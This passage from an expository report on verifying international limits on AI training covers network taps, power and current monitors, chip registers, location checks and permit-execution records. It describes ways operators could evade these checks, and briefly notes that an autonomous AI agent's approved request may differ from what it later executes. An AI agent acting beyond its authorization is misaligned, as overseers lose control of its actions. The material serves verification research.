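An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the rerun gives a different result, or the machines' results differ from one another, the two sides have to investigate. The sampling formula from the previous section also applies here, so 3,000 clean checks give 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the records are false, however much traffic there was. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so an operator that cheats would have to guess what future software might find.

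Cankaya does not specify what an investigation would involve. This is a serious gap, because either a hardware fault or cheating can cause a mismatch, and a government that treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

### What each side must trust

Each side has to trust its own small checking device, but neither has to trust the other's chips. The only parts both sides must trust are fibre splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which do no computing. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

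The operator mainly worries that the verifier's tap handles the operator's secrets. The split fibre lets the operator see every hash the tap sends, but a malicious tap might hide further information in the timing or the light itself. Cankaya therefore has the operator's equipment receive the hashes and retransmit them as a new signal. The operator could alter the hashes at this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device for comparison.

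In the sealed room, rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully, so each side puts a small, simple device in charge of its chips. The device passes the inputs to the chips but withholds the result the operator claimed, so a compromised chip can't return the expected answer without computing it. This division of work is sensible, but the comparison between the sides' machines fails if they all share a weakness. The machines would have to come from different suppliers and run largely different software.

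### Why the design needs guards

A tap is little use if data can leave by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that all or almost all communication must be intercepted. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the people who enter, the taps' cables, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would also occasionally examine a random sample of the equipment. Tamper-evident seals would help, but Cankaya doesn't expect them to stop a highly capable state on their own.

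The protection around the servers doesn't have to be perfect. Cankaya reports in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that one of the fastest known radio leaks from an isolated computer carried about 1,000 bits per second over three metres in a laboratory. At that rate, the 400 gigabytes of weights in the 200-billion-parameter example model would take about a century to leave the building. A short message could still get out, so the protection reduces the scale of cheating without ruling it out.

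The sealed room needs stricter protection because the verifier's programmable machines process the operator's weights and customer data there, and leaking even a few bits could matter. But the room might hold only three racks of servers, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

### A gateway for all outside traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the tap in more detail. Its "Secure Gateway Device" cleans the traffic as well as hashing it. Senders could hide information in the header fields that they can fill in freely, so the device overwrites those fields with random numbers. It then sends the messages on according to a fixed schedule.

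Neither side can be allowed to choose the random numbers, or it could use them to send messages of its own. The operator and the verifier therefore each commit to a number, reveal it, and combine the two:

r = a XOR b

Here a and b are strings of bits, and XOR gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. If at least one side picked its string at random, r is random too.

To estimate the data rate, Cankaya and colleagues take a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that answers users' questions. Each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second, and each token travels in its own message of about 200 bytes:

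100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 4.0 × 10¹⁰ bytes per second

That is 40 gigabytes per second. A programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash slightly more than this using 13% of its circuits. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives for this would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Real costs should be lower, since sending each token separately is very wasteful.

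Hashing each of these messages separately could also reveal the answers to the verifier. A language model chooses from about 200,000 possible tokens, so the verifier could hash every possible message in advance and look up the matches. If each hash covers 100 messages instead, there are far too many combinations to try.

So far the device is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for their example. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a hardware demonstration in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time. That seems plausible because similar equipment already exists. For example, the German stock exchange records its network traffic with 60 tapping devices.

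The largest weakness is in replaying the work. If honest replays don't match exactly, the verifier has to accept small differences, and data can be hidden in them. For 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues put the worst-case leak at 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay, which the previous section covers, would prevent most of this leakage. A hidden job could also still run behind the gateway, though its results would be hard to get out.

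### Taps inside the data centre

The gateway suits a data centre that serves users, because the questions and answers have to cross the boundary. Training is harder to follow there, since the gradients normally stay inside. Cankaya compares three places for a tap:

| Position of the tap | What it records | Cost as a share of the data centre | Share of traffic hashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the building | Instructions, questions and answers | Under 0.01% | All |
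| Links to data storage | Datasets, weights and checkpoints as chips load or save them | 0.3–0.5% | Probably all |
| Optical links between groups of chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% | Random sample |

Cankaya estimates the user traffic of a 200,000-GPU data centre at about 600 gigabits per second and prices equipment at the boundary to handle 100 times as much. The parts would cost only $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1, a real data centre of that size. None of these figures includes the guards, who may well cost more than the taps.

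A unit of 256 GPUs sends less than one gigabit per second across its boundary when serving users, but can exchange about 205 terabits per second with other units during training, which is too much to store in full. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every optical link, with a switch that connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. The operator can't predict which gradients the tap will capture, and each is distinctive enough to compare with a replay of the declared run.

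Fibre splitters can't tap the copper wires that often connect chips within a rack. Google builds groups of more than 9,000 chips, and a whole frontier training run could take place inside one without crossing a tap between groups. The optical switches are also scarce. At one per 256 chips, the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide would need about 61,000 switches, but manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with taps at the boundary and adding the others over months or years.

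Taps can also conflict with attestation. NVIDIA's newer protected modes encrypt the links between chips with keys that the operator can't obtain. A tap on one of these links would record data that nobody could decode later, so a regulator that wanted both kinds of evidence would have to ask that some links stay unencrypted.

A simpler option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, so that they can run finished models but can't train together. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* suggest that such limits affect training and running a model differently. But low-communication training needs very little bandwidth between groups, so a limit that stops ordinary data parallelism might not stop it.

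### The current drawn by one GPU

Electrical measurements do not require access to the operator's data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a coil around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current.

Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector was 97% accurate, but its detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% against one unfamiliar disguise. An additional test raised the rate again. Kimpson's method needs no examples of training. The verifier records the current while the GPU does only the declared work, here running a finished model or sitting idle, and fits a statistical model to these recordings. The software then checks new current readings in five-second windows and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows look unlike the recordings.

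The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These are excellent results for a single GPU, but false alarms would add up in a data centre. At the same rate, 2,000 GPUs would produce about 230 an hour. That rate is based on only one false alarm, so it is unreliable, but a practical system would probably still have to look for alarms on many GPUs at once. This would suit large training runs, which keep hundreds or thousands of chips busy together. The test also used a model of only 168 million parameters, and no operator tuned the disguise to defeat this detector.

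The monitor's performance depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, which a verifier would notice immediately. A more dangerous mistake was to use idle periods when setting the alarm threshold but not when fitting the model of normal work. The threshold then rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarm on declared work either. A verifier can catch this mistake by testing the monitor on known training. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it, while the working one flagged all of it.

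Training during the reference recording can also make the monitor fail silently. A small amount was enough in some cases, and the test with known training did not always reveal the problem. The verifier therefore has to control what runs on the GPU during the recording, or confirm what ran by another method, such as recomputation. Kimpson's monitor can then extend that check over many hours.

### The power drawn by a whole data centre

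Putting a sensor on every GPU would be laborious, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tests a single power meter for the whole building. The study simulates the meter's readings with a mathematical model and includes no measurements from a real data centre.

In ordinary training, thousands of chips compute together and then slow down while they exchange gradients. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with it. Answering users' questions produces no such steady rhythm. The pace of training drifts when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested, so a detector that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues use a sonar method that searches for the most likely path of a drifting frequency through noise. The method needs a power meter that takes at least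 two readings a second.

| Situation | Length of observation | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 5 minutes | At least 96% | 1% |
| Most effective disguise | 5 minutes | As little as 27% | 1% |
| Most effective disguise | 1 day | At least 87% | 0.1% |

The day-long check is the useful one for a regulator, because a 1% error rate every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day at every site. In small training experiments, disguising the run raised the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93% to 267%. At those rates, an operator would need 1.9 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match an ordinary run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

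The simulation gave 90% of the AI workload's peak power to one main job, so the results are weak evidence of how well the meter would detect a small training run among many other jobs. The meter detects a rhythm in power use, which other work can also produce, so an alarm is a reason to inspect but doesn't prove that training is happening. The error rates could also change a good deal in a real building. The study is a good reason to test meters at a working data centre, but not yet to rely on them.

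### Sensors in a dispersed training run

Suppose the five-member federation from the first section has meters at every site. Site 3's meter shows training for 24 days, as expected. The reading would be the same whether the site had trained its own model with 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold, or done a fifth of a 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, which is above it.

Training is also the declared work here, so detecting it is no longer suspicious. The sensors would be most useful during the other seven days of March. If the site declared its GPUs idle on those days, an electrical current monitor should detect any training within seconds.

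Comparing meter readings from several sites might show that they are part of the same training run. In a run such as INTELLECT-1, the nodes pause together to exchange updates, so the sites would slow down at the same moments. This method is already becoming less reliable, because Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo largely remove the shared pauses.

A boundary tap would provide much better evidence. In low-communication training, every site must send its updates and receive the results of the other sites' work. An auditor could choose one of the recorded updates, recompute site 3's work for that round, and check the result against a hash the verifier already holds. This would show that site 3 was contributing to a model trained partly elsewhere.

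The traffic at site 3 might not show how large the whole run was. In Covenant-72B, each node downloaded the other nodes' updates separately, so an auditor could count them. If a central server merges the updates first, site 3 receives only an average, and an average of five updates is the same size as an average of fifty. The auditor would need records from the server or the other sites to find out how many sites took part.

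Cankaya has called training across data centres a difficult edge case for the design, because the links carry so much data and are hard to secure. He doesn't consider this an immediate obstacle to an agreement, because very large new clusters will probably make it unnecessary to spread pre-training over several data centres. That looks optimistic, since Google and OpenAI have already trained models this way and, as Shilov reported, the industry is moving further towards it.

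For training in general, Cankaya proposes either drawing the monitored boundary around the whole cluster or sampling the traffic inside it. If the cluster spans several cities, the boundary would have to include the cables between them, which nobody could guard along their whole length. Sampling at each end of the cables seems more practical, and how much traffic to keep depends on the training method.

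In Epoch AI's 23-site example, a link used continuously at its full 6 petabits per second would carry about 65,000 petabytes a day. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use, storing it all would take €1.2 billion of hard drives a day. Storing a random 0.01% sample would take about €116,000 of drives a day, which a company that can build such a network could afford.

Low-communication training almost eliminates the bandwidth problem. A node in Covenant-72B would send and receive roughly 40 gigabytes in each round of about 21 minutes, or 2.7 terabytes a day. One €500 drive could hold ten days of that traffic, so a tap could hash everything. The dispersed runs that need the least bandwidth are the cheapest to record in full, and they are also the easiest to spread over ordinary internet connections.

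The guards are a harder problem. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs can easily support a guarded perimeter and a sealed room with three racks of machines. At a site with only two servers, the checking equipment could be larger than the hardware it monitors. Cankaya considers letting several sites share one sealed room, but the operator's confidential data would have to leave each site, and nobody has yet specified a protocol for transferring it. Boundary taps therefore suit a federation of a few large data centres much better than a network of hundreds of small sites.

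## Finding chips that nobody declared

Permits, attestation reports, replays and network recordings all describe machines that somebody has submitted for checking. The example federation could pass every test in March 2027 while site 3 trained another model on 500 GPUs in a building across town. *Undeclared compute* means chips, or hours of chip time, that nobody has declared to the verifier.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the verifier two tasks. The first is to account for all the chip time at known data centres, and the second is to make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The first task is mostly bookkeeping, but the second takes registers, informants and inspectors.

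### Accounting for chip time

With workload certificates, a verifier can subtract the certified chip time from the total available. The same subtraction works for any kind of declaration:

unexplained time = (chips × hours) − declared jobs − idle time − repairs

Take 1,000 chips, each with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If they work at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

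If 5% of the chip time is unexplained, the gap is 108,000 chip-hours, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Fifty chips could have spent the whole 90 days on something else. That much compute is well below any limit on a full training run, but above the 10²³ FLOP limit on fine-tuning in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

Gaps at several sites add up. Seven sites like this one could put 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP into a hidden run, above the level at which the treaty draft bans pre-training. A hundred could reach 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold. Spreading the work across a hundred sites loses efficiency, so if Epoch AI's trend holds, the model would be about as good as one trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single data centre. A 5% tolerance might be acceptable for one site, but it is too generous for an agreement that covers hundreds, unless the verifier also limits the total across sites.

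Some unexplained time has an innocent cause, such as hardware failure. Rahman notes that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 1,000 chips would have about 43 failures in 90 days. If each one stopped the whole site for an hour, the site would lose about 2% of its time. Ordinary breakdowns would not fully explain a 5% gap, though a gap that size would not prove cheating.

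An operator could also avoid leaving a gap by understating how efficiently its chips work. Suppose they run at 40% of their rated speed and the operator declares 35%. A job declared as filling all 90 days would really have taken 79, leaving 11 days, or 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, for something else. The verifier therefore needs its own estimate of how fast the job should run, which Baker and colleagues list among the open research problems. Timing a replay of one segment on the same hardware would help, and power meters could confirm the hours that the operator declares as idle.

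### Registers of chips

Chip-time accounting starts from the number of chips, which an operator can also understate. A register gets that number from the manufacturer. In the version Rahman recommends, which comes from a 2023 proposal on export controls, owners must report the chips they hold, transfer and take out of service. The books should then balance:

missing chips = chips made − chips at registered sites − chips in transit − chips scrapped

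If site 3 buys 2,500 GPUs and declares 2,000, the register shows 500 missing. Scrapping records are probably the weakest entries, because an owner could report working chips as destroyed. An inspector would have to check the serial numbers and watch the destruction.

Registers are especially useful against dispersed training, which needs more chips than training in a single data centre to get the same result. They work better for new chips than for old ones, because authorities can count new chips at the few factories that make them. Barnett adds that these factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and manufacturing machines.

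Chips already sold are harder to find. Smuggled ones may be missing from the sales and customs records that investigators would normally use. Governments may keep others at military sites closed to inspectors, or stockpile them because they expect a ban. A register that covered only new chips would leave a gap for years, since methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can combine old and new hardware in one run.

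### Checking location by signal delay

A register records where a chip is supposed to be. To check, a trusted server at a known place can send the chip a fresh random number to sign, and time how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ c × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

where c is about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose a company in Singapore buys a chip, and the chip answers a server there in 2 milliseconds. Even if signing took no time at all, the chip must be within 300 km. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so over an ordinary connection the limit is closer to 200 km. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be there.

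An operator can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the answer arrive early. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, so using several servers narrows its position to the area where the circles overlap. Like attestation, the method depends on the key staying inside the chip. With a stolen key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in another country.

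Real connections take indirect routes and add their own delays, which limits the precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that puts the precision at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A circle with that radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres. This is precise enough to show that a chip has left the country, but a hidden site in the same city as a registered data centre could easily go undetected.

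Location checks with this precision would reveal a group of AI chips in an area with no registered site. But they would only lead an inspector to a city, and wouldn't show which other chips a chip is working with. So Rahman seems to go too far in expecting that checks on enough chips would rule out distributed training by letting the authorities track down the nodes.

A chip that stops responding may have broken down, lost its connection or been moved somewhere it shouldn't be. At Meta's failure rate, 15.7 million H100s would have about 7,500 failures a day, so no regulator could investigate every chip that stopped responding. Rahman suggests watching for large numbers of chips that stop responding. This would probably expose an evader who withdrew 75,000 chips to cross the Californian threshold, but might miss one who withdrew 550 over several months to cross the European one.

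Barnett proposes that chips should work only if they keep proving their location, so a chip that stopped reporting would be useless to an evader. This requires the same kind of tamper-resistant hardware as offline licensing, so it could apply only to future chips. A long network failure could also shut down honest customers' chips.

### Location rules in December 2026

The United States is close to requiring checks on exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding it to the annual defence bill, which removed the last obstacle to its inclusion (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By 9 December, the House's final version of the defence bill included the act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days (The Business Times, *New export controls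 put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks by signal delay. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as one, so the department could choose audits alone.

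The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine.

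NVIDIA's products give Foster's account some support. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported that NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" outside the United States would have to use it. Neoclouds are newer companies that buy GPUs and rent them out. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates location from server data and signal delay, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

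That is under 1% of the world's AI chips. NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. Smugglers are also unlikely to install the software, so the most useful evidence may be a mismatch in a customer's records, such as buying 1,000 GPUs and reporting only 900.

Both measures are meant to keep chips out of China, which limits their value for overseeing training. The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States, so it wouldn't help find a hidden network inside the country. The act may also make a shared register harder to negotiate. In July, China condemned it and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A treaty would need a register that both governments could inspect, and China has little reason to trust one that began as an American export control.

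### Comparing the countermeasures

Rahman rates six ways of countering hidden training runs. The ratings assume that a government has put each measure into practice, and "burden" refers to the burden on people who are doing nothing wrong.

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
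| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These are one researcher's judgements, not the results of trials, but the low scores for the network measures are convincing. In Rahman's model, cutting each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the hardware cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But a government would have to impose that limit on everyone, and the average American connection already downloads at 310 megabits per second. Monitoring fails because the traffic is encrypted and, at less than 40 megabits per second per site, easy for an evader to disguise.

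No measure is highly effective against a government that wants to hide a training run. The government can falsify its own register, silence employees and delay inspectors, so verifiers need several independent sources of evidence.

### Counting memory as well as speed

The treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is based only on computing speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of NVIDIA's older A100s stay just under the limit at 15.8 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s. An unregistered site can therefore hold a much larger model than the limit was meant to allow.

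Rahman proposes requiring owners to register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). The largest model that fits at one unregistered site would then shrink from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. This lower limit would either worsen the overtraining that already weakens dispersed runs or force the evader to divide the model between sites. Rahman estimates that the evader would need about five times as many nodes for a model of the same quality, and that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50% more.

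These two estimates must measure different things. The nodes in Rahman's price list all cost about the same, so five times as many could hardly cost only 50% more. The 50% figure probably refers to the cost of a given amount of computation, regardless of the model's quality. An evader who cares about quality would face a much larger cost increase.

However, the memory limit would not cover the cheapest case. Rahman's $1.6 million network, which breaks the treaty draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, has two sites with 16 H100s each. Each site has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so neither would have to register. Covering them would require a lower limit, which Barnett accepts would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

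The burden on ordinary users would also grow as chips improve. Workstations and servers with eight H100s are well below the proposed limit. But according to Rahman's figures, a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips would exceed both limits, so a company might have to register after buying a single machine.

### Why more sites mean more exposure

A network of hundreds of sites is harder to hide than one server in an office, because it needs people to buy, install and repair the machines and pay the electricity bills. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of discovery during the run, independently of the others. The sampling formula gives a 2% chance that the authorities find at least one of two sites. Rahman's European case has 34 sites, which gives 29%. If the memory limit forced the evader to use five times as many, the chance would rise to 82%. The 1% is only an illustration,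 and the sites would not be fully independent, since one careful organiser might protect them all. But the example shows how a measure that merely makes evasion awkward can still help, by forcing the evader to use more sites, and why a two-site network is so hard to catch.

Rahman considers whistleblower programmes well suited to this problem because they need no new hardware. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of any resulting penalty, protects them from retaliation and has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme, with anonymous reporting, for violations of chip export rules. Rahman notes that the Senate has passed the bill, but it is not among the three export-control bills that The Business Times lists in the defence package. Even if it becomes law, the idea would still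 have to be extended to unauthorised training runs.

A reward set as a share of the penalty is limited by the size of that penalty. Under California's $1 million maximum, a share of 10 to 30% would pay at most $300,000. Employees of AI companies can have far more to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It also notes that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worry AI researchers come from legal conduct. A compute threshold would help, because hiding a run from the regulator would itself be illegal.

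Purchase records are another source of evidence. Rahman argues that private buyers in a market economy can hardly hide spending of hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, and suggests audits like those that banks and tax authorities use against financial structuring. NVIDIA now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information summarised by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Such records could expose a $441 million network, but they would be much less useful against the $1.6 million one, because its purchase would look like an ordinary order from a medium-sized company.

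Inspectors can follow up these leads. Rahman cites US and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities, which took place 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Inspecting a single node could yield evidence about the rest of the network. But newer methods let training continue when a node disappears, so inspectors should visit all suspected sites at once.

The visits also have to be hard to predict. Rehman objects to the phrase "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act because it could allow an operator to move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, especially for small sites, since two servers fit in a van.

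### Six independent layers

Each of these methods has an obvious way round it, so Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. They intend each one, once fully developed, to be able to verify an agreement by itself:

1. Security features in the AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Network taps record the data that passes between chips.
3. Power meters and other sensors show how much the chips worked, and trusted machines repeat some of the declared jobs.
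4. Whistleblower programmes encourage employees to report violations.
5. Interviewers question employees and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies collect their own information.

Suppose site 3's 500 hidden GPUs are contributing to the federation's run. They have no tap or meter, but the tap on site 3's declared machines may record updates that no declared site sent. A technician who works in both buildings might report the undeclared one. Two engineers might give conflicting accounts of the same week, or an intelligence agency might notice the delivery of the chips. To avoid detection, the operator has to evade all of these checks.

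If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation and they were fully independent, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.5⁶, or under 2%. Real layers would be less independent than that. A government that controls the chip maker could undermine the security features and also intimidate the employees whom the other side wants to interview. Checking both hardware and people is still valuable, because a flaw in a chip doesn't make an engineer less likely to reveal a violation.

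Some of the six layers are closer to ready than others. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff. Baker and colleagues expect that determined evaders could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers solve a long list of problems. They also warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and that governments could abuse improved lie detectors.

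The framework is also limited for dispersed training because Baker and colleagues designed it for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The network that could break the treaty draft's ban has 32 chips, and the one that could cross the European threshold has about 550. The layers might catch either network, but there is less reason to rely on them at that size.

### How governments could lose track

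All these methods work better while most AI chips are in a few large data centres. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates how easily they could reverse each change. Flaws in the monitoring of known chips are reversible, but losing track of chips is difficult to reverse because someone would have to find them all again. Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse because researchers would still know the published methods.

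Missing chips become a bigger problem as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years from now, which 16 H100s could do in four and a half years. At the high end, it would take 2.8 × 10²¹, which the same chips could do in about four days. Even a single small site would matter at the faster rate, though a few thousand missing chips might be tolerable at the slower one.

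Nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, and Barnett expects no clear warning before governments pass that point. He therefore recommends that governments act early by looking for existing stockpiles, putting location checks into the next generation of chips and keeping chip manufacturing concentrated. Registers and whistleblower protections seem worth having even if no treaty follows, because they also help enforce export controls and existing AI laws.

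Barnett's proposal to limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards rented cloud computing has greater drawbacks. It would keep chips where governments can count them, but it would give a few cloud companies more control over who can train a model and make it harder for hospitals, universities and volunteers to build networks on their own hardware.

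## Joining authority and execution records across several operators

Hospitals or universities that train a model together could use most of the methods described so far, but each method gives a regulator only part of the evidence it needs. A permit records what an operator was allowed to do, while attestation reports and replays show what some of its machines did. Someone still has to show that the run the machines executed was the one permitted, and then add up the compute used by all the operators.

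### Why permission does not prove execution

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, examined this gap for AI agents, which are programs that act on other computer systems with little supervision. In their design, an agent that wants to do something first sends a gateway a short public statement:

x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

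Here id identifies the agent, h_q is a hash of the exact request, h_c is a hash of the circumstances, pid is the version of the policy that applies, n is a single-use number, and t is the time. The agent adds a zero-knowledge proof that the request behind h_q satisfies the policy. The gateway can check the proof without seeing the request or the agent's private details. The agent can't reuse the proof for another request, because a different request has a different hash.

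All this happens before the agent acts. If q_auth is the request that the gateway approved and q_exec is what the agent then does, a valid proof does not imply that q_exec = q_auth. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández call this gap structural. The proof is computed from a description of the request, not from what the machine does later, so a better proof system wouldn't close the gap. Closing it takes evidence from the time of execution, such as attestation or a signed receipt. Circumstances can also change between approval and execution. A gateway might approve a request at noon because a safety test had gone well, and the agent might act on the approval an hour after someone withdrew the test result.

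Their prototype took about 0.35 seconds to produce a proof and 0.31 seconds to check it, including program startup. It ties each proof to one agent and one plan, but they list its link to execution as "Open". They also acknowledge that the proof system isn't secure against quantum computers, so a training permit that must last for years would need a different proof system.

A training permit does not show which program actually ran. An operator can present a valid permit for the approved code, gain admission and then load another program, and every check on the permit will still pass. Fenoglio and Treleaven's signed tokens have the same limit, since they determine only whether a site admits a job. Execution records cannot show that a run was authorised, because an unauthorised run produces equally good attestation reports.

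### Why each record needs the other's hash

Suppose an operator has one permit and has done two runs. If permits and execution records are separate files, the operator can show an inspector the permit next to whichever run looks better. Putting the permit's hash inside each signed execution record fixes which permit the operator relied on. But the operator could put the same hash in the records of both runs and show a different record to each of two inspectors. The permit's issuer therefore also needs a link from the permit to one execution record.

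Two files can't contain each other's hashes, because adding the second hash to the first file would change the first file's own hash. A third document gets round this:

1. The permit contains hashes of the approved code and starting weights.
2. The execution record contains the hash of the permit.
3. The operator sends the issuer the hash of the execution record, and the issuer signs a receipt that contains both hashes.

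The issuer signs only one receipt for each permit, or one for each stage if the permit covers a long run.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes a similar chain for a finished model. The chain starts with a signed record of the training data, followed by records of the weights, the model's installation on particular machines, and each answer it gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so a regulator could trace a single answer back to the training data. The records include token and parameter counts, which would allow a rough estimate of compute with the 6ND formula, but they have no field for a permit or for the compute an operator used. The text is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and expires on 2 October 2026.

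### One run split among three operators

In this version of the example run, three operators take unequal shares of training a 200-billion-parameter model on 8.4 trillion tokens. They train for 24 days and merge their weights once an hour, or 576 times.

| Operator | Share | H100s | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4,000 | 3.36 trillion | 4.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| B | 35% | 3,500 | 2.94 trillion | 3.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
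| C | 25% | 2,500 | 2.10 trillion | 2.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Total | 100% | 10,000 | 8.40 trillion | 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Each operator's share is well below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the total is just above it. A regulator who received three separate reports would have no reason to investigate further.

The shared record below is a sketch that combines published parts, not a deployed system. The permit comes from Fenoglio and Treleaven, the hashes of code and weights from VerifiableFL, and the links between records from Sharif. After every round, each operator signs a record like this one:

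| Field | Operator A's entry for round 100 |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Run 17, round 100 |
| Previous record | Hash of A's record for round 99 |
| Permit | Hash of A's permit, which allows 4.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP in March 2027 |
| Operator | A's public key |
| Code and data | Hashes of the training program and of this round's data |
| Starting weights | Hash of the merged weights from round 99 |
| Compute used | 7.0 × 10²¹ FLOP this round, 7.0 × 10²³ so far |
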